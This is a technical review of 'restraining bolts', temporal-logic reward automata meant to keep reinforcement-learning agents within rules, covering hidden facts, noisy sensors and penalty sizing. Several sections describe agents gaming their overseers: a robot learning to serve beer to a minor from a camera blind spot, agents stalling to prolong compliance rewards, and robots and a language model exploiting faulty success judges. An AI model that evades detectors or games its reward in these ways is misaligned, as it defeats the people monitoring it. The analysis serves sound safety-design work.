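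An automaton that is reset to its start state after each violation no longer records whether the whole trace satisfies the formula, so its rewards differ from those the formula alone would define. The 2025 paper by Neufeld and colleagues therefore analyses the product directly rather than through a history-dependent process. The product is still an ordinary MDP with an optimal policy, but the reward that policy maximises comes from the resetting automata.

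### An optimal policy can break the rule

If the party in the example lasts seven steps instead of three and nothing else changes, serving once still earns 1, but serving at every step earns 7 − 5 = 2. The optimal policy is then to serve seven drinks to a guest who should get at most one. (At six steps the two policies tie.) Theorem 6 still applies to the longer party because it concerns only the total reward. Whether the policy with the highest total also obeys the rule depends on the numbers the bolt's author chose.

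The optimal policy can also depend on whether an agent is rewarded after every step or only for the complete trace, as Brafman and colleagues point out. Suppose the host of the three-step party replaces the penalty with a reward of 1.5 for satisfying "at most one drink". If the bolt gives this reward after every step at which the rule still holds, serving once earns 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 and serving three times earns 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, so the optimal policy follows the rule. If the bolt gives the same reward only at the end, serving once earns 2.5 and serving three times earns 3, so the optimal policy breaks the rule.

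De Giacomo and colleagues are not entirely consistent about compliance. They say in the abstract that the agent conforms to the bolt "as much as possible". In the seven-step party, the optimal policy breaks the rule even though full compliance is possible, so the phrase is accurate only if the bolt's rewards are large enough to outweigh anything the agent could gain by breaking the rule. They treat the choice of that scale as important but outside the paper's scope. In the section on implementation, they write that with enough training the learned policy will in general satisfy the specifications. They are more careful in the conclusion, the only one of the three statements that matches what they prove: "we do not guarantee the hard satisfaction of constraints even after training".

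Neufeld and colleagues remarked in 2025 that their earlier normative bolts did not guarantee that an optimal policy would minimise violations. They call a policy maximally compliant if, from every state of the product and for every rule, no other policy has a lower expected discounted count of violations. This definition ignores the task reward, so in the seven-step party the policy that serves once and the policy that never serves anyone are both maximally compliant. The host wants the maximally compliant policy with the highest task reward, and maximising a sum of rewards finds it only if the penalty is high enough. Here any penalty above 6 is enough, since seven drinks earn only 6 more than one.

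A maximally compliant policy can still violate rules. If every available action carries some risk of a violation, the lowest achievable violation count is above zero. If obeying one rule means breaking another, there may be no maximally compliant policy. Discounting also makes early violations count for more than late ones. With γ = 0.9, two violations seven steps from now count for about 0.96, less than a single violation now.

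### Finding the policy takes a further guarantee

Theorem 6 turns one learning problem into another, and how well an agent solves the new problem depends on its learning algorithm. Tabular Q-learning is guaranteed to converge only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state of the product, including actions that break the rule. The robot's estimate for "serve" in state "one" becomes accurate only if the robot keeps serving second drinks, so the guarantee of an optimal policy requires violations during learning.

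Convergence in the limit does not bound the number of steps the agent needs to learn a good policy. Such a bound would need further assumptions about the environment, and for some temporal-logic objectives over infinite traces, no learner can have one. The product has the same optimal policies whether the agent uses a table or a neural network, but a network only approximates the values, so the convergence guarantee for tables does not cover it.

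The theorem guarantees an optimal policy, but not that the policy will comply with the rule. In the 2019 experiments, De Giacomo and colleagues stopped each training run at a time limit, chosen for each problem so that the agent always found a policy that complied. Those policies were generally not optimal, so the theorem does not describe what the runs typically produced.

The training setup also differed from the formal problem. An episode ended as soon as the automaton reached a state in which the formula was satisfied, so the agent could not keep collecting the reward for it. To speed up learning, the bolt also gave part of its reward early, as the automaton progressed towards satisfying the formula. This is a form of reward shaping, and only some kinds of shaping leave the optimal policy unchanged. The paper omits the details of its shaping for lack of space. The experiments are therefore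 evidence that agents can learn to follow a bolt in small simulated tasks, but they do not test the optimality result.

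## Checking whether the agent can obey a rule about things it cannot see

A bolt can penalise an agent over facts that the agent has no way of perceiving, so whoever attaches the bolt should first find out whether the agent is able to comply. Theorem 6 doesn't help with this, and its claim about optimal reward can also fail when facts are hidden. The trouble lies in the independence condition that the proof takes for granted, under which the hidden fluents ℓ add nothing to a prediction of the next step:

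*P*(*q*′, *s*′, ℓ′ | *q*, *s*, ℓ, *a*) = *P*(*q*′, *s*′, ℓ′ | *q*, *s*, *a*)

### Two doors and a light

An agent walks from an entrance through a hall to a junction with two doors. As it enters the hall, a light comes on, amber or blue with equal probability. Amber means the left door is forbidden for the rest of the episode, and blue means the right door is. The light goes out before the agent reaches the junction. There the agent goes left, goes right or refuses to choose, and the episode ends. Choosing either door earns a task reward of 1, and the bolt subtracts 10 if that door is forbidden.

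The agent perceives its position and the light, which is amber, blue or off. The bolt has a sensor on each door, giving the fluents *left* and *right*, and a fluent *leftBanned* that keeps its value once the light has come on. Its violation specification is

◇((*left* ∧ *leftBanned*) ∨ (*right* ∧ ¬*leftBanned*))

The automaton has two states, "clean" and "broken". It doesn't need to record the colour, because the bolt can still read *leftBanned* when a door opens.

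An agent that remembers the colour takes the permitted door and earns 1. An agent that acts only on its current state and the automaton's state has the same information every time it reaches the junction, because the light is off and the automaton is in state "clean". Each door is forbidden half the time, so entering earns 1 − 10/2 = −4 on average, even if the agent picks a door at random. The best this agent can do is refuse to enter, which earns 0.

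The example meets the assumptions that De Giacomo and colleagues state. The agent and the bolt use different features. The next agent state and the next fluents depend only on the current agent state, the current fluents and the action. If one ignores the fluents, the agent's states form an ordinary MDP, since the ban never affects where the agent goes or what the light does. The automaton is as small as possible. The definition of a solution allows policies that depend on the whole history of agent states, so "go right if the light was amber" is allowed.

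The equation nevertheless fails at the junction. Going left breaks the rule with probability 1 if *leftBanned* is true and probability 0 if it is false. Without conditioning on ℓ, the probability is one half. If the proof held, a policy would have the same value under every fluent configuration, but here going left is worth −9 when *leftBanned* is true and 1 when it is false. Theorem 6 therefore needs the independence condition as an extra premise.

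In their 2020 restatement, De Giacomo and colleagues still say that considering only the current *q* and *s* does not prevent an optimal solution, but the two-door example shows that it can. They conceded in their 2018 preprint that an agent without access to the fluents may miss better policies that use them, but the policy lost in this example relies on a light that the agent itself saw, not on the fluents.

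### What the reduction needs

The two-door problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives observations that may look the same in different states. The full state is (*q*, *s*, ℓ) and the agent observes (*q*, *s*). The closest published statement of the missing premise comes from work on reward machines for POMDPs. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, call a reward machine "perfect" if every history that the agent can produce satisfies

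Pr(*o*ₜ₊₁, *r*ₜ | *o*₀, *a*₀, …, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = Pr(*o*ₜ₊₁, *r*ₜ | *o*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

where *o* stands for observations and *x*ₜ is the machine's current state. In words, once the agent has the latest observation and the machine's state, the rest of its past is useless for predicting the next observation and reward. They prove that an optimal policy based on those two things is then optimal for the whole POMDP. Their machines read only what the agent observes. A bolt's automaton reads more than that, so its state counts as one more observation, and the condition becomes that the agent's past adds nothing to (*q*, *s*).

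This condition is weaker than the one in the proof of Theorem 6. Suppose the bulb in the hall is dead. The hidden ban still determines which door breaks the rule, so the proof's equation fails as before. But the agent's past now contains no clue about the ban, so memory does not help and no policy can do better than refusing. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds even though its proof does not apply. The proof's equation is also too strong because it includes ℓ′. A fluent for the colour of the host's hat would violate it, because today's colour predicts tomorrow's better than *q* and *s* do, even though no rule depends on the hat.

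*Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* (Ronca, Licks and De Giacomo, 2022), co-written by one of the bolt's inventors, states the condition in a general form. It defines a Markov abstraction as a way of sorting histories into finitely many states, in which two histories may share a state only if they give the same probabilities for the next observation and reward under every action. The bolt at the two doors fails this condition because it puts "amber, then off" and "blue, then off" in the same state, although going left brings a penalty of 10 after one and no penalty after the other. Ronca and colleagues describe the 2019 setting as simpler than their own because that setting still assumes Markov transitions.

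An automaton can pay out exactly the right rewards and still be a poor memory. In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, an agent presses a button and a cookie appears in one of two rooms, neither of which it can see from the hallway. They compare three machines that all pay 1 for eating the cookie:

- The simplest pays correctly but gives the agent no memory to work with.
- A machine with three states sends the agent to the blue room and, if there is no cookie there, to the green one.
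- A machine with four states also tracks where the cookie must be, given what the agent has seen, and is the only perfect one.

The three-state machine already leads to an optimal policy, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that also seeing the fluents at each step would not help an agent that already observes the full state of its environment, but might help one that observes only part of it. The agents in the work on normative bolts observe the full state, so they do not have this problem.

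### When the agent can comply

Even an agent with the best available policy may be unable to obey the rule. For example, how hard the cocktail-party rule is to obey depends on where the guests sit.

In the 2019 experiment the two guests kept their seats, so the robot could predict each guest's age from the table. After about a minute of simulation, it had learned to give each guest one drink and one snack in accordance with the rule. Similarly, one of the robots in Sapientino perceives only its coordinates, but these determine the colour because the coloured cells never move. When an agent's features predict the fluent like this, the agent can obey the rule without seeing the fluent, once it has trained enough to learn the correlation.

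Breakout doesn't meet the independence condition. The ball bounces off a brick but flies through a gap, so bricks that the agent can't see affect where it sees the ball next. Individual bricks are missing from *s* and also from the automaton state *q*, which has to record only how far the left-to-right order has progressed. Failing the condition removes the theorem's guarantee but doesn't mean that the agent will break the rule, and in Breakout the agent still learned to clear the columns in order.

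If the guests wander about, the robot can no longer infer ages from tables, but it can still obey the alcohol rule by serving everyone juice. A cautious policy like this complies even though the agent's features don't predict the fluent, but it can lose reward. The robot may lose little, because a delivery of juice earns as much as a delivery of beer. At the two doors, a cautious agent gives up the whole task reward of 1, so caution is the better policy only if the penalty is large enough. With a penalty below 2, an agent without memory earns a higher return on average by entering, and it breaks the rule half the time. For an agent that remembers the colour, any penalty above zero is enough to make obeying the rule the better policy.

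The other half of the host's rule, exactly one drink per guest, may become impossible to obey. Suppose two guests change seats at random between deliveries and the robot cannot tell them apart. The first drink cannot break the rule. The automata then record that one particular guest has been served, but the robot doesn't know which seat that guest is now in. A second drink goes to the wrong person half the time, and stopping after one leaves a guest without a drink. No policy available to the robot keeps the rule more than half the time, however large the penalty. This is the "pigs to fly" case, and it contradicts a remark by De Giacomo and colleagues in their 2018 preprint that an optimal policy is guaranteed to satisfy the goal formulas.

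### Remedies and what they cost

The bolt's author can sometimes solve the problem by changing the formula so that the automaton records the missing fact. Rewriting the two-door rule in an equivalent form achieves nothing, because the smallest automaton depends only on which traces the formula accepts. The new formula has to disagree with the old one about some trace, preferably one that never occurs. This version works:

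(*leftBanned* ∧ ◇*left*) ∨ (¬*leftBanned* ∧ ◇*right*)

This formula tests *leftBanned* only at the first step the automaton reads, when the agent enters the hall. The two formulas differ only on traces where the ban changes midway, which never happens here. The automaton now has four states: a start state, "left banned", "right banned" and "broken". At the junction, the agent sees whether the state is "left banned" or "right banned", takes the door that isn't banned and earns a reward of 1 without any memory of its own.

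A more general method keeps the rule unchanged and adds a second formula with a reward of zero. The fluent *minorAhead* is true when the person in front of the robot is under age. The formula ◇(*Last* ∧ *minorAhead*) is true whenever *minorAhead* holds at the latest step, so its two automaton states correspond to the fluent's current value. With this formula in the bolt, the robot can serve beer to wandering adults and juice to wandering minors.

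A drawback is that the agent now receives the hidden fact. For example, a host who had kept the guests' ages inside the bolt has now revealed them to the robot. Each fluent reported this way can also double the number of combined automaton states.

An automaton that reads only what the agent has observed gives the agent no hidden information. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes one for environments with deterministic transitions. In the paper's example, an agent must fetch a key, use it to reach a toilet in a locked room, and then sit on a sofa elsewhere. The smallest correct reward machine records whether the agent has been to the toilet but not whether it has the key, because the key doesn't affect the reward. An agent outside the locked room therefore can't tell whether the door will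 open. Wu and colleagues add a "transition machine", an automaton that records what is needed to predict the next observation. Their method infers both machines from logged traces, and an agent using both converged to the optimal policy in a 25-by-25 grid. A transition machine helps only if the agent has at some point observed a clue to what is now hidden.

The same limit applies to memory inside the agent. At the two doors, one remembered bit is enough. For larger problems, the usual choice is a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next and can be hard to train. Li and colleagues tested agents that could see neither the fluents nor the automaton state. In one task, a vehicle with a forward-facing camera must fetch a package and return home without running a red light, but it cannot see the light when it reverses through the junction. A standard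 recurrent learner made little progress on this task or the other two that used neural-network agents. An agent with a separate network trained to estimate the automaton state from the history performed about as well as one that could see the true fluents.

That network needed 2,000 episodes labelled with the true automaton states for each task. These episodes totalled 103,000 steps for the traffic light task and 3.7 million for a task about matching colours to their names. A bolted agent's task is easier because it receives the automaton state and only has to remember what that state leaves out. Still, the results suggest that it would be unwise to add a recurrent network and assume it will work.

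The remaining option is a better sensor, which at the two doors would be a light that stays on. Sensors and memory can partly replace each other. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Topcu (2017), in *Sensor Synthesis for POMDPs with Reachability Objectives*, illustrate this with three cells in a row and a treasure in the last. The agent loses if it grabs for the treasure in the wrong cell or walks into a wall. If all the cells look alike, it needs three memory states to count its moves and be sure of succeeding. With a sensor that recognises the last cell, it needs only two.

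Choosing the cheapest adequate sensors is a hard problem. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja, 2024) shows that no algorithm can always determine whether a given sensor budget is enough to reach a given level of performance. The problem is decidable for agents without memory. It is NP-complete if those agents also choose their actions deterministically, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) looks for the smallest number of distinct observations that lets a memoryless, deterministic agent do as well as one that sees everything. Adding a sensor also means rebuilding the agent, which the bolt was meant to avoid.

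### A test before training

The following test needs a simulator, or a set of logs, that records both the agent's features and the bolt's fluents.

1. **Collect data.** Run the agent with random actions and record *q*, *s*, ℓ and *a* at every step, along with the next *q*′ and *s*′. The runs have to include forbidden actions, and every situation that matters has to come up many times.
2. **Compare predictions.** Fit three models that predict *q*′ and *s*′. Give the "current" model *q*, *s* and *a*. Give the "history" model the agent's earlier observations and actions as well. Give the "fluent" model *q*, *s*, *a* and ℓ. Compare their accuracy on episodes that none of them was fitted to.
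3. **Look for a safe policy.** Wherever the fluent model does better than the current model, list the fluent configurations that are compatible with what the agent knows. An action is safe if it avoids a violation under all of them and leads only to situations that offer another safe action. The policy also has to fulfil any positive requirements before the episode ends.
4. **Price the hidden fact.** In a problem small enough to solve exactly, compute the best reward for an agent that sees ℓ and for one that doesn't. The difference is the most that any remedy could gain.

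If the fluent model predicts no better than the current model, the hidden fluents don't matter and the reduction in Theorem 6 is sound. If the history model beats the current model, memory carries useful information. If only the fluent model does better, memory won't help, and the designer has to reveal the hidden fact to the agent, add a sensor or accept a more cautious agent. In the two-door example, the current model is right half the time about the result of going left, while the other two models are always right. If the bulb is dead, only the fluent model is always right.

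For small tables, counting outcomes is enough for step 2. Continuous features can be checked with statistical tests of the Markov property, such as the one in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020), which uses models trained to predict both forwards and backwards in time. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that these tests check whether observations several steps apart are independent given the observations between them, which is much harder to establish for continuous variables. Such a test on logs of *q*, *s* and *a* can detect that history matters, as it does when the hall light works. It would not detect the problem with the dead bulb, so it cannot replace the comparison with the fluent model.

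Step 3 can be done exactly if the designer has a full model of how actions affect the fluents. The algorithm tracks which hidden states are still possible and checks whether some policy reaches a compliant end with probability 1. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, this problem is decidable, but the computation can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Limiting the agent's memory and the number of added sensors makes the problem NP-complete, and their program handled models with ten thousand states.

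When episodes have no length limit, it is undecidable whether some policy complies with at least a given probability, such as 95%. *REBA* (2026) reports that the general problem is also undecidable for rules over infinite traces, although researchers have found decidable classes in which the hidden state is revealed from time to time. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) presents a practical algorithm that searches for policies satisfying such rules and can be stopped at any time with a sound result. A designer who has only logs can still carry out step 3, but a transition missing from the logs may be rare rather than impossible, so an action that looks safe in the logs may be unsafe.

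## Allowing for errors in the bolt's own sensors

A bolt can also misread the facts it does observe. De Giacomo and colleagues assume that its sensors extract every fluent correctly, but a real bolt might have to determine from a camera image whether a guest has just taken a drink.

A single bad sensor reading can distort the bolt's rewards for the rest of the party. Suppose the robot reaches past one guest to serve another, and the bolt reads *serve* as true for the wrong guest. Under the one-drink rule, that guest's automaton moves from "none served" to "one served", and no later reading can move it back. When the guest gets a first drink, the automaton enters "violated" and the bolt penalises the robot for a drink that the rule allows. If the bolt instead misses a real drink, the automaton stays in "none served" and the robot can serve a second one without penalty.

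Small error rates add up quickly. If the bolt wrongly reads *serve* as true with probability ε at each step, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false reading in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε = 0.01 and a party of 100 steps, this is 63%. With ε = 0.001 it is about 10%, but ten guests need ten automata, and the chance of a false reading in at least one automaton is again 63%.

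*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon et al., 2026) measured this effect on reward machines. The agent moves around an 8-by-8 grid and has to visit all six coloured shapes, red before blue and blue before green. The experiment flipped each of the five fluents with a fixed probability at each step. Flip rates of 0.5%, 2% and 5% put the machine in a wrong state in 15%, 46% and 75% of episodes.

### A bolt that reads images

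Verma, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Perfect Observability is a Myth*, built a restraining bolt that allows for such errors. They imagine a hospital guard who wants a patrol robot to skip safety checks on people with high security clearance, and who has to recognise those people on a camera feed. Their bolt has a separate image classifier for each fluent, which returns the probability *p* that the fluent is true. Two thresholds turn this number into a reading:

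- Above 0.9, the fluent counts as true with high confidence.
- From 0.5 to 0.9, it counts as true with low confidence.
- Below 0.5, it counts as false.

The automaton then makes its usual transition, but the bolt subtracts a fixed penalty for each low-confidence fluent involved. The penalty is usually smaller than the reward for satisfying the formula, so an uncertain success still earns some reward. Verma and colleagues apply the penalty as each transition happens and leave the automaton unchanged, because distinguishing the two levels of confidence in the automaton would turn a transition that requires *n* fluents into 2^*n* transitions.

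They tested the bolt on a 6-by-6 grid where the agent, which also sees only images, has to reach a green square. The agent loses 1.5 points of reward for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. The four rules were to stay on the edge, to avoid the top-right corner, to visit that corner only once, and to visit either the top-right or the bottom-left corner, but not both, and only once. The researchers tried up to three standard learning algorithms per rule and report that the agent followed the rule in all eight combinations.

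In the test with two corners, the classifier for the bottom-left corner never gave a probability above 0.87, while the one for the top-right corner worked perfectly. Both detours earned the same reward from the automaton, but visiting the bottom-left corner always incurred the penalty. The trained agent went through the top-right corner. The penalty should have this effect, since it favours behaviour the bolt can verify. However, the paper reports no run without the penalty, so the agent might have preferred that corner anyway.

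The bolt failed on Breakout, where the rule was to clear the left column of bricks eventually. After 2.8 million frames the agent had an average reward of −240 and did not follow the rule. Since it had not learned to play the game either, this result reveals little about noisy sensors. (The agent in the original bolt experiments did learn its Breakout rule.)

The grid results are also weaker evidence than they look. Verma and colleagues judged compliance by inspecting the agent's behaviour themselves, although a grid simulator tracks the agent's position and could have counted violations exactly. The printed formula for "only once" is ◇(*t* ∧ ○¬◇*t*), where *t* means that the agent is in the top-right corner. It allows an agent to visit the corner three times and then leave for good, because the part in parentheses is true at the last visit. The reported rewards, which average between 64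 and 81, are puzzling too. The agents took at least 59 steps on average, which should leave them with about 12 at most unless the figures include the bolt's own rewards.

The charge applies only to fluents that the bolt reads as true, which is a further gap in the design and matters most for prohibitions. If the classifier gives *minor* a probability of 0.45, the bolt treats the guest as an adult and applies no charge for the uncertainty.

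### Keeping a probability for every automaton state

Instead of committing to one automaton state, a bolt can keep a probability for each of them, known as a belief. If *b*(*q*) is the current probability of state *q*, and *P*(ℓ) is the probability that the sensors assign to the fluent configuration ℓ, the new belief is

*b*′(*q*′) = Σ *b*(*q*) *P*(ℓ)

where the sum covers every pair of *q* and ℓ that leads to *q*′.

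Suppose a guest has definitely not been served yet, and the bolt gives *serve* a probability of 0.7 at one step and 0.2 at the next. With a threshold of 0.5, the automaton moves to "one served" and stays there. If the bolt instead tracks the probability of each state, its belief after the two steps is 0.24 for "none served", 0.62 for "one served" and 0.14 for "violated". The agent receives these three numbers instead of a single label, and the bolt can apply 14% of the penalty.

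A threshold is hard to choose because a sensor's accuracy differs from the probability that a detection is correct. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two coffee machines on a grid of 108 cells. The sensor detects 99% of coffee machines and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other cells. Because 106 cells have no coffee machine, false alarms are common enough that a detection is correct only 65% of the time. A threshold of 0.9 would reject every detection from this sensor. In the paper's experiments with detections that were correct 80% of the time, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 prevented the agent from learning the task. Belief tracking performed well without a threshold.

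Belief tracking can go wrong when the same uncertainty affects several readings. Li and colleagues showed this in 2024 with a robot that had to dig up gold and take it to a depot. If a cell has a 30% chance of containing gold, digging there twice still gives a 30% chance of finding it, because the cell either contains gold or doesn't. The update above treats each dig as independent, so the probability rises to 51% after two digs and 1 − 0.7^*k* after *k* digs. The trained robot therefore dug repeatedly in the same place. In another task, a cleaning robot had to make sure that three kitchen chores were done. It wandered outside the kitchen while its belief that someone had already done them rose towards certainty.

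Thresholding caused different failures. The mining robot gave a cell a 60% chance of holding gold, dug up worthless pyrite there, and headed straight for the depot. In the traffic light task, a thresholding agent reversed through red lights without seeing them. It assumed that it had broken no rule because the light was probably not red. The agent with belief tracking waited for green. Li and colleagues trained all these agents on true rewards, so the failures come from mistaken beliefs about the automaton, not from a reward the agent could game.

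Their best method, the network that estimates the automaton state from the whole history, needs true automaton states for training. Parac, Ardon and colleagues instead add general knowledge about the world to the belief update. They read the fluents with a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, and weigh each reading by the model's known error rates and by which combinations of fluents are possible. Every object on their grid has both a colour and a shape, so a reading of "red" with no shape is probably a mistake. In their worked example, the belief that the agent has not yet reached a red object stays at 94% after such a reading. After a reading of "red" and "circle" together, the belief that the agent has reached a red object rises to 84%.

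The table gives the percentage of successful episodes with fluents flipped at random. The ordering task is the one described above. In the avoidance task, the agent has to visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order without touching a triangle.

| Task | Flip rate | Trusting every reading | Belief with independent readings | Belief with error rates and world knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
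| Ordering | 0.5% | 84 | 74 | 91 |
| Ordering | 2% | 55 | 0 | 79 |
| Ordering | 5% | 16 | 0 | 52 |
| Avoidance | 0.5% | 82 | 80 | 90 |
| Avoidance | 2% | 70 | 75 | 85 |
| Avoidance | 5% | 42 | 59 | 79 |

The simple belief update did worse than no belief on the ordering task, because its probabilities spread over too many states to be useful. The fuller version depends on good estimates of the sensor's error rates, which Parac, Ardon and colleagues obtained from labelled trajectories. At 5% noise, success on the ordering task fell from 52% to zero when they assumed twice the true error rate, but assuming half the true rate did no harm.

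Even the fuller version can't make up for a sensor that barely works. In a simulated task where a robot arm closes and locks a drawer and a window, the model correctly judged whether the window was fully open only 59% of the time. The agent succeeded in 53% of episodes, compared with 97% when it trained on true labels. A different learning algorithm reached 92% with the same noisy readings, so the drop in success also depends on the algorithm.

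A bolt's author may also want a different automaton when the sensors are noisy. Parac, Nodari and colleagues found that an automaton learned from noisy data could outperform the correct handwritten one. The correct automaton had a direct transition to success for the rare case where the agent detects the coffee and the office in the same step. False readings repeatedly added a little probability to that transition, and this ended episodes early. The learned automaton accumulated this probability more slowly.

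### When the agent learns to exploit misreadings

The bolt rewards or penalises the agent according to its sensor readings, so the agent learns to produce favourable readings whether or not they are accurate. Suppose that serving beer earns 10, serving juice earns 6, and the guest at table two is a minor. The bolt deducts 20 when it detects a violation. It detects 95% of violations when the robot serves from the front, but only 10% when the robot serves from behind and blocks the camera. On average, beer from the front earns 10 − 19 = −9 and beer from behind earns 10 − 2 = 8. Since juice earns only 6, the highest-earning policy is to serve beer to the minor from behind. The robot can learn this policy from the rewards alone, without knowing that there is a camera.

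A penalty above 40 would make juice the better choice. If the camera detected nothing from behind, no penalty would be large enough. If it instead missed half of all violations at random, wherever the robot stood, beer would earn 10 − 10 = 0 and the robot would serve juice. A sensor that is fairly unreliable everywhere can therefore restrain an agent better than one that is excellent except in one spot. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty reward signals for language models, makes the same point about systematic errors, which a policy can exploit only if it can reach whatever triggers them. In one experiment it covers, a model found outputs that an automated judge wrongly accepted, and training collapsed in five of ten runs. Of the wrongly accepted outputs, 88% were empty.

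Neither of the methods above prevents this. The low-confidence penalty has no effect when the classifier is confidently wrong or scores a violation below 0.5. Belief tracking adds another opportunity, because an agent can raise its belief by staying where a reading is ambiguous. In the coffee example, three readings from the same cell raise the probability of having found coffee from 65% to 88% and then 96%, although the agent has learned nothing new. Parac, Nodari and colleagues, whose agents earn rewards based on such beliefs, report that this had little effect in their experiments.

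Training on sensor readings alone can work if the readings are good. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier on labelled examples, then trains a reward-machine agent entirely on the classifier's output. The agents reliably carried out the tasks in a grid world and a simulated robotics domain, as judged by the true labels.

Researchers have measured exploitation in robot tasks where a vision-language model judges whether the robot has succeeded. In *Assemble-Nut*, a task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the model's reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found the same pattern when GPT-5 and Gemini models supplied the reward. Robots learned behaviour that the models scored as good progress, but the robots' true success rate stayed near zero. In contrast, a model trained specifically to judge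 robot videos mostly gave low scores to robots that had failed.

These detectors rewarded success, so an agent could gain from false reports of success. A bolt penalises violations, so the agent gains when the bolt misses one. In both cases, making the detector stricter increases errors of the opposite kind. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, describes a success detector that wrongly accepted 26.1% of failures. Better instructions reduced this to zero on the same clips, but the detector then recognised only 68.8% of real successes. A bolt tuned to miss fewer violations would likewise penalise more harmless actions.

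A detector's accuracy before the agent trains is a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards, because training changes which situations the agent visits. The survey also describes an agent that used 16 episodes to calibrate its own detector for object placement. The detector later reported success in 699 attempts and was wrong about 91% of them. The bolt's author should therefore check the detector on episodes from the trained agent, against a simulator's records, a better sensor or a person's judgement. If the agent has found a blind spot, those episodes can be added to the detector's training data, but the agent then has to train again and may find another.

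## Choosing the sign and size of the constraint reward

Even a bolt with perfect sensors restrains the agent only if its rewards are large enough. De Giacomo and colleagues leave the scale to the bolt's author, who may know only the order of magnitude of the task rewards. That magnitude can be a poor guide to the scale needed, because the gain from breaking a rule may build up over many steps.

### The price of a violation

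Suppose that breaking a rule brings extra task reward worth *G*, discounted to the moment of the decision, and that the bolt charges a penalty *p* after a delay of *d* steps. The agent maximises the sum of the two, so it breaks the rule whenever

*G* > γ^*d* *p*

The penalty therefore restrains the robot only if it is larger than the gain from breaking the rule. A penalty of 7 would be enough at the seven-step party, where the gain was 6. But if the host later doubled the reward for each drink, the gain would rise to 12 and the same bolt would stop working, even though the rule had not changed.

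With γ = 0.999, a violation that earns the agent one extra point at every later step is worth up to 1/(1 − γ) = 1,000 points. A penalty of 10, chosen to leave a safe margin over task rewards of about 1, would be too small by a factor of 100.

### Paying the merchant to obey

The sign of the bolt's reward matters as well as its size. In 2024 Neufeld and colleagues illustrated this with a small version of the merchant game, in which the bolt pays *r* at every step at which the merchant isn't breaking a rule against cutting wood. The merchant starts in a dangerous area, under attack. Beyond it lie a rock, a tree and the market. Extracting a resource earns 50 and each item unloaded at the market earns 100. The paper compares three policies:

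- **Obey.** The merchant fights its way out, extracts ore at step 2 and sells it at step 10. The task pays 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰, and the bolt pays *r* at each of the steps 0 to 9.
- **Cut wood.** The merchant also extracts wood at step 4 and sells both items. The task pays 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰, and the bolt withholds its payment at step 4.
- **Stall.** The merchant stays in the dangerous area and keeps making escape attempts that always fail. After 15 attempts the episode ends with a loss of 50. The bolt pays *r* at each of the steps 0 to 14.

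Obeying beats cutting wood if the one lost payment outweighs the wood:

*r*γ⁴ > 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰, or *r* > 50 + 100γ⁶

With γ = 0.9 this means that *r* has to be above 103.14. Stalling brings five more payments than obeying, at steps 10 to 14, but forgoes the ore and incurs the final loss. Obeying is therefore better only if

*r*(γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴) < 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵

which requires *r* to be below 59.99. No value of *r* meets both conditions. At *r* = 50 the merchant cuts wood, and at *r* = 110 it prefers to stand among the bandits and collect its payments.

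Changing the discount factor can help. With γ = 0.8, any *r* between 76.2 and 123.3 satisfies both conditions. With γ = 0.99, however, the gap widens, and *r* would have to be both above 144.1 and below 41.2. Neufeld and colleagues also point out that the agent's builder may already have tuned γ to the task.

The calculation subtracts one reward for one violation. Under the 2019 definition, the bolt gives a reward only while the trace so far satisfies the formula, and "never cut wood" stays false once the merchant has cut wood. The merchant would then lose every reward from step 4 to step 9, and any *r* above 22.01 would deter it. This threshold is well below 59.99, so the conflict disappears among these three policies.

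The problem recurs if the merchant can stall for a few steps, then fight its way out and sell the ore. Waiting postpones task rewards worth 75.37 but adds constraint rewards at the end, which increases the merchant's return whenever *r* is above 21.62. A bolt that rewards compliance would then need an *r* both above 22.01 and below 21.62, which is impossible. The paper does not consider this fourth policy, but it reports that agents in its experiments got stuck in cycles to prolong their constraint rewards. In 2026 Neufeld and colleagues called this tendency "procrastination".

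### Charging for violations instead

Giving the merchant a reward of *r* at every step except the one with the violation is the same as giving it *r* at every step and subtracting *r* when it cuts wood. Only the subtraction discourages cutting. The constant reward would be harmless if every episode had the same length, because it would add the same amount to every policy's return. But the merchant can make its episode longer, so the constant reward encourages it to do so.

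The normative restraining bolt drops the unconditional rewards and keeps only the penalty. With a penalty *p* at step 4, obeying is worth 75.37, cutting wood is worth 143.04 − 0.6561*p*, and stalling is worth −10.29. Any *p* above 103.14 makes obedience the best policy. Stalling is always worth less than obeying, because the penalty affects neither value. The lower limit on *p* is the same as for *r*, but there is no upper limit.

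### Paying only at the end

The original formalism has another way to avoid stalling, which is to keep a positive reward but pay it once. The author attaches a reward *R* to the formula

□(*at_tree* → ¬*extract*) ∧ ◇*Done*

which becomes true only when the episode ends without any wood having been cut. If the payment comes at step 9, the last step at which the per-step bolt would have paid, the obedient merchant earns 75.37 + 0.3874*R* and the woodcutter still earns 143.04. Obeying is better if *R* is above 174.7. If the payment arrives with the sale at step 10, the threshold is 194.1.

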